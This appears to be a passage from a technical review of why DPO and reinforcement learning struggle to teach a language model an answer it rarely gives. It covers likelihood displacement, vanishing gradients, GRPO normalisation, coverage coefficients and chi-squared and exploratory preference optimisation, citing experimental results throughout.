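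For a one-word answer, the upward push on the chosen response would exactly cancel the squeeze, leaving only the first result in the table. In longer responses, the two no longer cancel once the texts diverge, because the model then predicts their tokens in different contexts, each with its own softmax. At every later position in the rejected response, probability moves towards the token the model already favoured there. Because the parameters are shared, this can also change the model's predictions for other text.

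Razin and colleagues instead blame similarity between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Earlier explanations had pointed to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or tokens, and the preceding SFT. To test whether any of these factors was necessary, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

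The preferred token lost at least 21 percentage points of probability at some stage in every run. When Llama was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. When OLMo was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of Yes became much more likely. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they used base models without SFT, and when they trained with IPO.

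Squeezing is a poor explanation for these runs. The responses are one token long, and the chosen token was usually the model's most probable one, so squeezing should have made it even more probable. The runs also show that displacement doesn't require an improbable chosen response. They don't rule out squeezing in long responses, though, and both mechanisms could easily operate together. Squeezing moves probability to the answer that was already most probable, whereas Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that probability moves to answers whose internal vectors point in the direction that separates the chosen response from the rejected one.

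From their theory they derive a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. In UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified which pairs contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

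### When a falling probability does harm

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, and show that this can happen in safety training. When they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

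The risk is probably greatest when training is meant to change the model's usual answers. The most probable answer is then the unwanted one, and squeezing moves probability back to it.

Yan and colleagues show that the probability of the chosen response can also fall while the model improves. They simulated DPO with a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Responses started at a probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. When the chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the chosen ones became more likely at first and then less likely over a long run, while responses outside the preference data gained probability. This was still the mildest of the four cases they tried, and the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6.

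They then trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics with four combinations of data. The chosen solutions came from the model itself or from the dataset, and the rejected ones came from the model or from Qwen-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the solutions' average token probabilities before and after DPO, converted from log-probabilities. The last column shows the share of test answers that got full marks from GPT-4, which was 44.5% before training.

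| Source of chosen / rejected | Chosen | Rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model / model | 69.7% → 69.6% | 69.5% → 69.3% | 47.5% |
| Dataset / model | 23.9% → 28.0% | 70.3% → 65.4% | 44.2% |
| Model / Qwen | 70.8% → 70.9% | 32.6% → 23.9% | 44.5% |
| Dataset / Qwen | 27.7% → 29.3% | 31.8% → 29.4% | 46.6% |

The chosen solution became less probable only when the model had written both the chosen and rejected solutions, and training on those pairs gave the best score. The pattern was clearer when Yan and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version on the same pairs. Its score rose from 32.2% to 37.1% with pairs written by the larger model, even though the chosen solutions became less probable. When the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones from Qwen, the chosen solutions became more probable but the score dropped to 26.8%.

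DPO made the improbable dataset solutions more probable, but with the model's own answers as the rejected responses, one epoch closed only about 15% of the gap in log-probability between the dataset's solutions and the model's own. An average 200-token solution would have become more than ten trillion times as probable, but the model would still almost never write it.

Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the rejected response's probability. This explanation fits the best score in each model but not the order of the other scores. In the smaller model, the data that produced the steepest fall also produced the second-best score. The data sources also differ in the quality and style of their solutions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of low probability.

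### Does implicit preference strength predict slow learning?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, use a measure called implicit preference strength (IPS) to judge how hard pairs will be to learn. Their subject is hallucination in models that answer questions about images. They don't print a formula for IPS, but their description fits a quantity they define elsewhere in the paper,

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

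which is the reference log-ratio $c$ with its sign reversed, so negative values mark misranked pairs. The match isn't certain. The values they list for this quantity on their own pairs average only 0.017, far below the IPS figures, perhaps because they averaged over tokens.

One study compared human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V, a public dataset, with two kinds of pairs that the model wrote itself. In the "focus" pairs, the model wrote the chosen response with an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image, and the rejected response with that part erased. In the "robustness" pairs, it wrote the rejected response from a noisy image.

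| Pairs | Average IPS | Standard deviation | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V (off-policy) | −58.52 | 147.08 | 68.3% |
| Focus (on-policy) | 12.35 | 25.61 | 8.5% |
| Robustness (on-policy) | 45.58 | 60.56 | 44.2% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the large negative average as a sign that DPO will learn slowly from the off-policy pairs. They also argue that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. This second claim can't be right at the start of training, because every pair gets the same weight then.

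A misranked pair has further to go before its ranking flips, so IPS should carry some information about learning speed. But Zhang and colleagues don't test whether pairs with lower IPS take longer to learn. They compare final results, and their full method also changes the content of the pairs and adds another loss. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.1 before training, 86.4 after DPO on the RLHF-V pairs and 87.4 after the full method. Without the robustness pairs, the method scored 85.3, even though the focus pairs had by far the smallest share of negative values. That version still beat DPO on the RLHF-V pairs on the other three benchmarks. Low IPS accompanied worse performance in most comparisons, but this doesn't show that it predicts slow learning.

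The IPS also doesn't show whether the chosen response is improbable, which is the most important difficulty here. Two extremely improbable responses have an IPS of zero if they are equally improbable. To detect this problem, a developer has to look at the probability of the chosen response itself.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

Two studies from 2026 examine losses that should stop the chosen response's probability from falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. The original derivation applies this penalty to every possible response. They prove that the same loss follows from a penalty on only the responses in the dataset, which lets probability move to other responses without penalty.

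The KL divergence belongs to a family of penalties of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

with $f(t) = t\log t$. This function is smallest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimum under the weaker penalty cuts every dataset response to 37% of its reference probability or less. Pipano and colleagues therefore call a function displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

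Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, whose minimum is at 1. In effect, a response gets a larger beta as its probability falls. They compared SquaredPO with DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the untrained model. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's won 50.8% and 51.0%. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less probable in each of the next three with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The probability of chosen responses still fell on average with SquaredPO, but by less. Neither loss improved the summaries much, so SquaredPO mainly helped by protecting the model against damage from long training.

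A more common precaution is to add an SFT term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Yuan tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on tasks involving company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. Training widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses until the rejected text was about a million times less probable per token than under the reference model. More than 96% of the widening came from suppressing rejected responses. The SFT term prevented displacement, but the chosen responses remained roughly as probable as they were before training.

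The damage varied by task. Over eight runs, accuracy fell by an average of 0.55 percentage points at extracting details from filings and 3.5 at writing structured tool calls. Accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. The preference pairs contained no extraction or sorting examples, so lack of coverage alone can't explain why sorting fell so much more than extraction. Yuan suspects that sorting suffered most because its one-label answers were least like the long chosen responses, but ran no version without the SFT term and doesn't claim to know whether the suppression caused the loss.

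## Why does reinforcement learning stall when the model almost never gives the preferred answer?

In DPO, the training data contain the preferred response even if the model would never write it. Reinforcement learning trains only on responses the model samples, and it learns by comparing their rewards. Suppose the model opposes a public policy in a thousand differently worded answers, and the reward model gives them all the same low score. Because the scores don't differ, they provide no signal for how to update the model.

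### A bound on the gradient

In their 2023 paper on vanishing gradients, Razin and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem. Let $V(x)$ be the average reward of the model's responses to a prompt, with every reward between −1 and 1. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,T\,\gamma\;\text{STD}^{2/3}$$

where STD is the reward standard deviation, $T$ is the response length in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can move the logits. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient can vanish however poor the answers are.

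The proof starts from the fact that probabilities sum to one, so a model can't make all its responses more probable at once. A reward that is the same for every response therefore has no gradient. Razin and colleagues split the responses by how far their reward lies from the average. Those within a distance $d$ contribute at most $2T\gamma d$ to the gradient. Those further away can each have a larger effect, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\text{STD}^2/d^2$, so they contribute at most $4T\gamma\,\text{STD}^2/d^2$. Setting $d$ to $\text{STD}^{2/3}$ gives the bound.

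Earlier work showed that the gradient vanishes when a model puts nearly all its probability on one response. Language models seldom do that, but the new theorem shows that the gradient also vanishes when a model's responses earn similar rewards, however varied their wording. Razin and colleagues expect similar rewards both when training is meant to reverse an existing behaviour and when the task looks unlike the pretraining text.

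A similar bound holds for PPO, whose gradient equals the ordinary gradient each time it collects fresh responses. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with larger gradients still outweigh a prompt with a tiny one.

The bound can be very loose. In the two-answer example, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, it allows a gradient of up to 0.6, while the true gradient is about 0.001. The theorem shows that the gradient eventually vanishes, but the example gives a better idea of how slow learning becomes.

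### Learning times in the two-answer example

Let $p$ be the probability of A, which starts at 0.001. As before, the model's only parameter is the log of A's probability over B's. Reinforcement learning maximises $p$, whose slope with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$. SFT on answer A maximises $\log p$, whose slope is $1-p$. The initial gradient towards A is therefore about 0.001 under reinforcement learning and 0.999 under SFT.

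With very small steps and no KL penalty, the times until A and B are equally likely are

$$T_{\text{RL}} = e^{c} - e^{-c} + 2c, \qquad T_{\text{SFT}} = c + 1 - e^{-c}$$

where $c$ is again the starting deficit, 6.9 in the example.

| Starting probability of A | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 14.8 |

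While A is rare, SFT closes the deficit at a nearly constant speed of 1, so the time it takes is roughly the deficit, or about $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is A's starting probability. Under reinforcement learning, the speed is roughly A's current probability. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 500 time units, doubling it again takes about 250, and so on, for a total of roughly $1/p$. If A starts out ten times rarer, SFT takes about 2.3 time units longer, while reinforcement learning takes about ten times as long.

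Razin and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers with orthogonal inputs. To make the correct label the most probable one, reinforcement learning needs time that grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$, while SFT needs time that grows no faster than $\log(1/\text{STD})$.

DPO with a beta of 1 took 1,005 units of time on the same example, almost the same as reinforcement learning, but DPO slows down towards the end. Reinforcement learning starts slowly and accelerates. It spends about 90% of its time raising the probability of A from 0.1% to 1%, so a developer would see almost no progress for most of the run.

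### Separating small gradients from missing samples

The times above assume the exact expected gradient, which is the average over infinitely many samples. In a real run, the model also has to sample A before the reward can reinforce it. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being A, the probability that at least one of eight is A is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. Otherwise, all eight get zero reward, and the reward produces no update.

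Sampling more responses makes the estimate of the gradient more accurate but doesn't make the gradient larger. With 8,000 responses, about eight would be A, which is enough for a fairly accurate estimate, but the gradient would still be about 0.001.

Razin and colleagues tested whether small gradients do harm on their own by choosing classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the expected gradient exactly. They used a simple network on handwritten digits (MNIST), a ResNet18 on small photographs (CIFAR10), and BERT-mini on sentence similarity (STS-B).

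They first trained each model to spread its probability evenly over several randomly chosen labels for each input, five for the images and three for the sentences. They then declared a single label correct and gave it a reward of 1, and the others −1. For 10% of the inputs, the correct label was one the model had learned not to give.

Reinforcement learning did well on the other 90% of inputs but failed to reach a high reward on this 10% within 5,000 passes through the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. The failure was worse with plain gradient descent than with Adam, and changing the learning rate made little difference. Razin and colleagues also raised the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5, so that the model started with a fairly good average reward. Reinforcement learning still got stuck, as the theorem predicts.

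This is good evidence that poor sampling isn't the only obstacle. The models are tiny classifiers, though, and generating text brings back the sampling problem.

### Results on the GRUE benchmark

Razin and colleagues ran their text experiments on GRUE, a collection of seven language tasks with automatic rewards. They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog and IMDB, and T5-base on the other five tasks. Both models were already small and old in 2023. The table gives the average reward on the training data, with PPO as the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

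| Dataset | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo (describing tables) | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen (sentences from given words) | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 (translation) | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog (conversation) | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
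| IMDB (continuing film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

In the first three datasets, many prompts had both a low average reward and a reward standard deviation close to zero. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its attempts scored about equally badly. Reinforcement learning fell furthest behind SFT on NarrativeQA and ToTTo, and beat it on three of the other four datasets.

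The pattern also holds for individual prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much that reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. Neither comparison proves that small gradients were the cause. Poor sampling could produce the same pattern, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, and SFT has an advantage because it trains on the correct answers.

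They then tried three standard remedies on the three affected datasets. A higher learning rate enlarges every prompt's update, so the stuck prompts still contribute only a small share. A higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus both make the model's output more varied, but nearly all the extra variety is useless because the space of possible texts is so large. None of these changes improved the training reward. On NarrativeQA, the best of them reached a reward of 0.080, compared with 0.101 with the default settings. A round of SFT before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537.

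Razin and colleagues found that on some datasets, including NarrativeQA, a small amount of SFT before reinforcement learning worked almost as well as the full amount. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual SFT steps, followed by reinforcement learning, the model reached 96% of the reward it got after full SFT and reinforcement learning. The short SFT left a noticeably worse model than full SFT did, but it greatly reduced the number of prompts with near-zero reward standard deviation, and reinforcement learning then made up almost all of the difference. It is unclear how far this result extends to larger models. It is also unclear how far it extends to human preferences, since none of the rewards came from a model of them.

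### How the reward model affects the gradient

The reward standard deviation depends on the reward model as well as on the language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the reward model's effect. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly, which doesn't measure how far apart it scores them. A reward model that gives A 0.51 and B 0.49 ranks them as accurately as one that gives them 1 and 0, but it produces a gradient fifty times smaller.

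Developers often rescale rewards, which removes simple differences in scale. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model's scores vary widely across responses the language model never writes but are nearly equal across those it does write. Two language models trained with the same reward model can therefore learn at very different speeds, and one may hardly learn at all.

The 2023 theorem concerns the gradient at a single moment, so the gradient could still grow soon afterwards. The 2025 paper rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. This result assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with its main predictions. In some experiments, training on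 a learned reward model with higher reward variance gave better results than training directly on the true reward.

High variance in reward won't teach the model the target stance if the variance comes from other differences between answers. A learned reward model seldom gives two texts exactly the same score, so in RLHF the gradient is rarely zero. But if every sampled answer opposes the target stance, the differences in score probably come from tone, length or fluency, and training will improve those instead.

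### What group normalisation changes

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and gives each response the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Dividing by the standard deviation looks like a direct cure for a small standard deviation. It does help, but much less than one might expect.

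Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that when every answer is simply right or wrong, several popular algorithms climb different functions of the same quantity, the probability $p$ of a right answer. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, climbs $p$ itself. GRPO with very large groups climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and averaging the gradients of only the correct responses comes close to climbing $\log p$, as SFT does. Their formulas for finite groups give these figures for the two-answer example:

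| Method | First push towards A | Time until A reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.0010 | 1,013 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.0026 | about 390 |
| Averaging correct responses, groups of 8 | 0.0080 | about 130 |
| GRPO, unlimited groups | 0.032 | 63 |
| SFT | 0.999 | 7.9 |

With groups of unlimited size, GRPO's first push is 32 times that of REINFORCE. With groups of eight, it is only 2.6 times as large, because 99.2% of groups contain no A. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. A developer would need thousands of responses per prompt to get most of the theoretical benefit here.

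GRPO also changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives that a prompt the model gets right with probability $p$ has an effective weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO, and $p(1-p)$ under a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A prompt that the model gets right half the time has 250 times the weight of the two-answer example without the division, and 16 times with it. Hard prompts still count for less under GRPO, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, ignoring any KL penalty, the size of GRPO's gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within the group.

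*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes averaging over only the correct responses. Larger groups then bring the objective closer to $\log p$, which restores the missing factor of $1/p$. But a group with no correct response still produces no update.

If the training objective includes a KL penalty, these groups can even pull the model back towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

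*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several ways to deal with uninformative groups. DAPO detects them and samples again, GRESO predicts which prompts will produce them and skips those prompts, and RL-ZVP constructs advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. These methods waste less computation, but none of them gives the model a better answer than the ones it has sampled. Davis and Recht likewise point out that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

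### Setting the strength of the prior

Researchers don't control how strongly an ordinary pretrained model favours its usual answer. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters.

In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five, but in some games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. The message after a failed try with the key is the same in both cases, so the player has to decide when to give up on the key. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that this one has is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the chance exceeds about 44%, so the best policy is to switch after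 the second failure.

The player in the training games switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models learned to do almost the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After this training, the models chose the hammer 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two, closer to the best policy in both cases. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a choice less likely as well as more likely, provided the model already picks the alternative fairly often.

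The next experiment made early switching rarer in the training games, from 1 in 23 of the decisions made after two failures to 1 in 23,000. Each reinforcement-learning run had 102,400 attempts. At 1 in 23, the model learned to switch in nine of ten runs when each group had 4 attempts. At 1 in 232 and below, it learned to switch in none of 90 runs. Those runs reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because they kept rewarding the key.

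The runs also tended to succeed or fail completely. The test covered nine pairs of obstacles and tools. Across 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of the pairs in 138, on all nine in 53, and on some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Success on some prompts can evidently teach a model to change its answer on others. The two-answer example can't show this because it has only one prompt.

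Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If $q_i$ is the untrained model's chance of doing so in one attempt at the puzzle in group $i$, and $N$ is the group size, this number is

$$D = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right]$$

A run had an even chance of succeeding when the expected number of successful groups was about 35. The chance was about one in ten when the expected number was 10, and about nine in ten when it was 80. In the two-answer example, A appears in one of every 125 groups of eight answers, so if the same threshold applied, a run would need about 4,400 groups to reach an expected 35 successful ones.

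With the total number of attempts fixed, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256. The number of groups with at least one success explains this drop, because larger groups mean fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little. The expected update doesn't explain it, because in this version of GRPO it hardly depends on group size and, if anything, slightly favours large groups.

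Whether an answer is too rare to learn also seems to depend on the number of attempts. Every run had failed at a rate of 1 in 232, but when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues allowed four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs succeeded, almost exactly as the count predicted. Repeating puzzles also helped, while restarting from the original model lost the progress already made.

When the main tests were repeated under twelve changes to the training recipe, the count was always the best predictor, but the threshold moved. A strong KL penalty raised the threshold by about half. Dividing by the standard deviation did the same, even though it speeds up learning in the two-answer example. This may be because the optimiser already rescales each update, which would cancel much of the benefit.

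The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and shouldn't be applied to chatbots. The largest model had 85 million parameters, rewards were all or nothing, and the fitted formula failed to predict the threshold for learning rates or model sizes outside the range used to fit it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining. Its final version won only 60% of the games in which nothing had changed, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they couldn't run reinforcement learning on it or test the threshold.

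## How many comparisons and samples does a larger gap require?

A larger gap requires more data as well as more training time. When the preference pairs come from the model and it rarely writes the preferred answer, few pairs include that answer, and raters spend most of their time comparing one unwanted answer with another. Theorists have calculated how the number of labels and samples grows as the preferred answer gets rarer, usually in terms of the coverage coefficient.

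### Counting useful comparisons

The coverage coefficient, which averages the target-to-reference probability ratio over the target's responses, is 1 when the two policies are the same. In the two-answer example, a target that gives A a probability of 0.999 has a coefficient of

$$0.999 \times \frac{0.999}{0.001} + 0.001 \times \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 998$$

A label helps to rank A and B only if the pair contains one of each. If the model writes A with probability $p$, two independent answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The number of pairs needed therefore grows almost in proportion to the coefficient:

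| Starting probability of A | Coverage coefficient | Pairs with one A and one B | Pairs needed for 100 useful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 18% | 556 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2% | 5,051 |
| 0.001 | 998 | 0.2% | 50,050 |
| 0.000001 | 998,001 | 0.0002% | about 50 million |

A warm start that raises the probability of A from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the average label about 90 times as useful. This gain doesn't apply to off-policy pairs. If another model or a person wrote an A for every pair, every label would be useful, and the gap would require extra updates but no extra labels. For such data, we have to measure coverage against the source of the responses.

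### Why fixed data must contain the target's responses

A sample-complexity guarantee gives a number of samples large enough for an algorithm to come within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of a target policy's average reward, with a chosen probability. It holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, so a typical problem may need far fewer samples.

In offline learning, the developer collects all the pairs before training starts. Suppose the responses come from the reference model, and the reward estimated from them has a root-mean-square error of $e$ on that model's responses. For a policy with a coverage coefficient of $C$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the policy's responses to about $\sqrt{C}\,e$. An estimate with an error of 0.01 on the reference model's responses could therefore have an error of 0.32 on the target's. This happens if the estimate is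 accurate for B but poor for A, which rarely appears in the data.

Such errors do damage when the estimate undervalues the target policy or overvalues the policy that training produces. The target's coefficient limits the damage from undervaluing the target. But training selects for high estimated reward, so it can produce almost any policy, including one that favours responses the data never contained. A guarantee for DPO or ordinary RLHF therefore depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could learn, which can be enormous even if the data cover the target well.

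### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues remove that dependence by penalising the trained model's own coverage coefficient. The coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, up to scaling and a constant, so they call the method chi-squared preference optimisation. They keep the KL penalty as well, because without it DPO's algebra no longer works. In the DPO loss, let $z$ be a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The only major change is to replace $\log z$ with

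$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The penalty works because it grows faster than the possible error. The error is at most about $\sqrt{C}\,e$ and the penalty is $\beta C$, and $\sqrt{C}\,e - \beta C$ is at most $e^2/(4\beta)$ for any $C$. The KL divergence grows far too slowly to offset the error in this way. In the two-answer example, it is about 6.9 for the target, while the coverage coefficient is 998.

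Huang and colleagues show the difference with four possible answers and a dataset of $n$ pairs. Two of the answers are so rare that about 14% of datasets contain neither. The data then can't show which of the two is good, and the algorithm may guess wrong. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a beta of 0.05, their formulas give these results after a wrong guess:

| Answer | Reference model | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | Chi-squared |
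|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fairly good | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Common, bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |

Neither method could have found the rare good answer. The data covered the fairly good answer well, but DPO shifted the model from that answer to one that no rater had seen. A larger beta prevents this but keeps the model closer to the reference model, so the model gives the common bad answer more often. In a more complex version of the example, no value of beta works for DPO.

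Adding an SFT term doesn't solve the problem either. In the version Huang and colleagues analyse, the term rewards the model for keeping probability on the reference model's responses. The reference model in this example gives the two rare answers equal probability, so the term can't favour the right guess over the wrong one. Earlier guarantees for this combination relied on the assumption that the set of possible models is convex, which isn't true of language models.

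With the new penalty and the best choice of beta, the number of pairs that suffices is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is now the target's coefficient alone, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of pairs. The best beta depends on $C$, which the developer doesn't know, and a beta chosen without it gives a bound that grows with $C^2$.

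The chi-squared method makes learning from poor data safer because it holds the model back from unseen bad answers. It also holds the model back from rare good answers, so a large gap is still hard to close. Suppose a model gives answer A 0.1% of the time and answer B otherwise, and A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With a beta of 0.1, the KL optimum raises A to 96%, while the chi-squared optimum raises it only to 0.9%. To raise A to 50%, the chi-squared method needs a beta of about 0.002, compared with 0.14 for the KL penalty.

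The guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences don't come from a hidden reward, good coverage of the target alone isn't enough for any algorithm, however many pairs it has.

They tested the method by training Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline, and the table shows the average win rate over three runs.

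| Beta | Passes through the data | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The new method degrades much less with long training and a small beta. However, its chi-squared penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model at the same beta, so comparing the two methods at equal beta makes the new one look better than it is. Their best results differ by less than the margin of error. All the runs used the same starting model, so they don't test how many more comparisons and samples a larger gap requires.

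Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the guarantee assumes the reference model wrote the pairs. Other models often wrote them, including proprietary ones whose probabilities aren't public. Their method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and gives a response a high probability only if all of them do. PEPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the target, and the method doesn't require knowing where the data came from. But the proof is for a model that works like a lookup table and doesn't generalise between prompts.

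### Searching for answers the model doesn't write

Online training collects new labels as the model changes. Online DPO, for example, keeps adding pairs written by the current model to the training data. This doesn't help if the model never writes the preferred answer.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this with only two possible answers. For any beta below about 0.087, there is a reference model from which online DPO can fail for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with its regularised reward staying at least 1/8 below the best possible. At a beta of 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The number grows as beta shrinks because a better answer can start out rarer and still be worth learning. For a fixed starting model, beta does not affect how long the search takes. A pair of identical answers leaves the model unchanged, so in the two-answer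 example the first useful pair arrives after about 500 rounds on average.

Their alternative, XPO, searches deliberately. In each round, the current model writes one response and the reference model writes the other. Training then minimises the DPO loss plus a term that penalises the model for giving high probability to the reference model's responses. In the two-answer example, the reference model nearly always writes B, so the extra term starts to raise the probability of A before any rater has seen it.

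This is the SFT term from the previous method with its sign reversed. Moving away from familiar responses is useful online because raters can check the new ones, but it is dangerous with a fixed dataset, where nobody will. The guarantee for XPO holds even if the starting model has poor coverage, provided that certain conditions limit how much there is to explore. With real prompts, though, suppressing the usual answer also shifts probability to a vast number of useless ones, which must be ruled out with labels. In a small experiment, XPO matched less exploratory versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels.

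### Better data from each round

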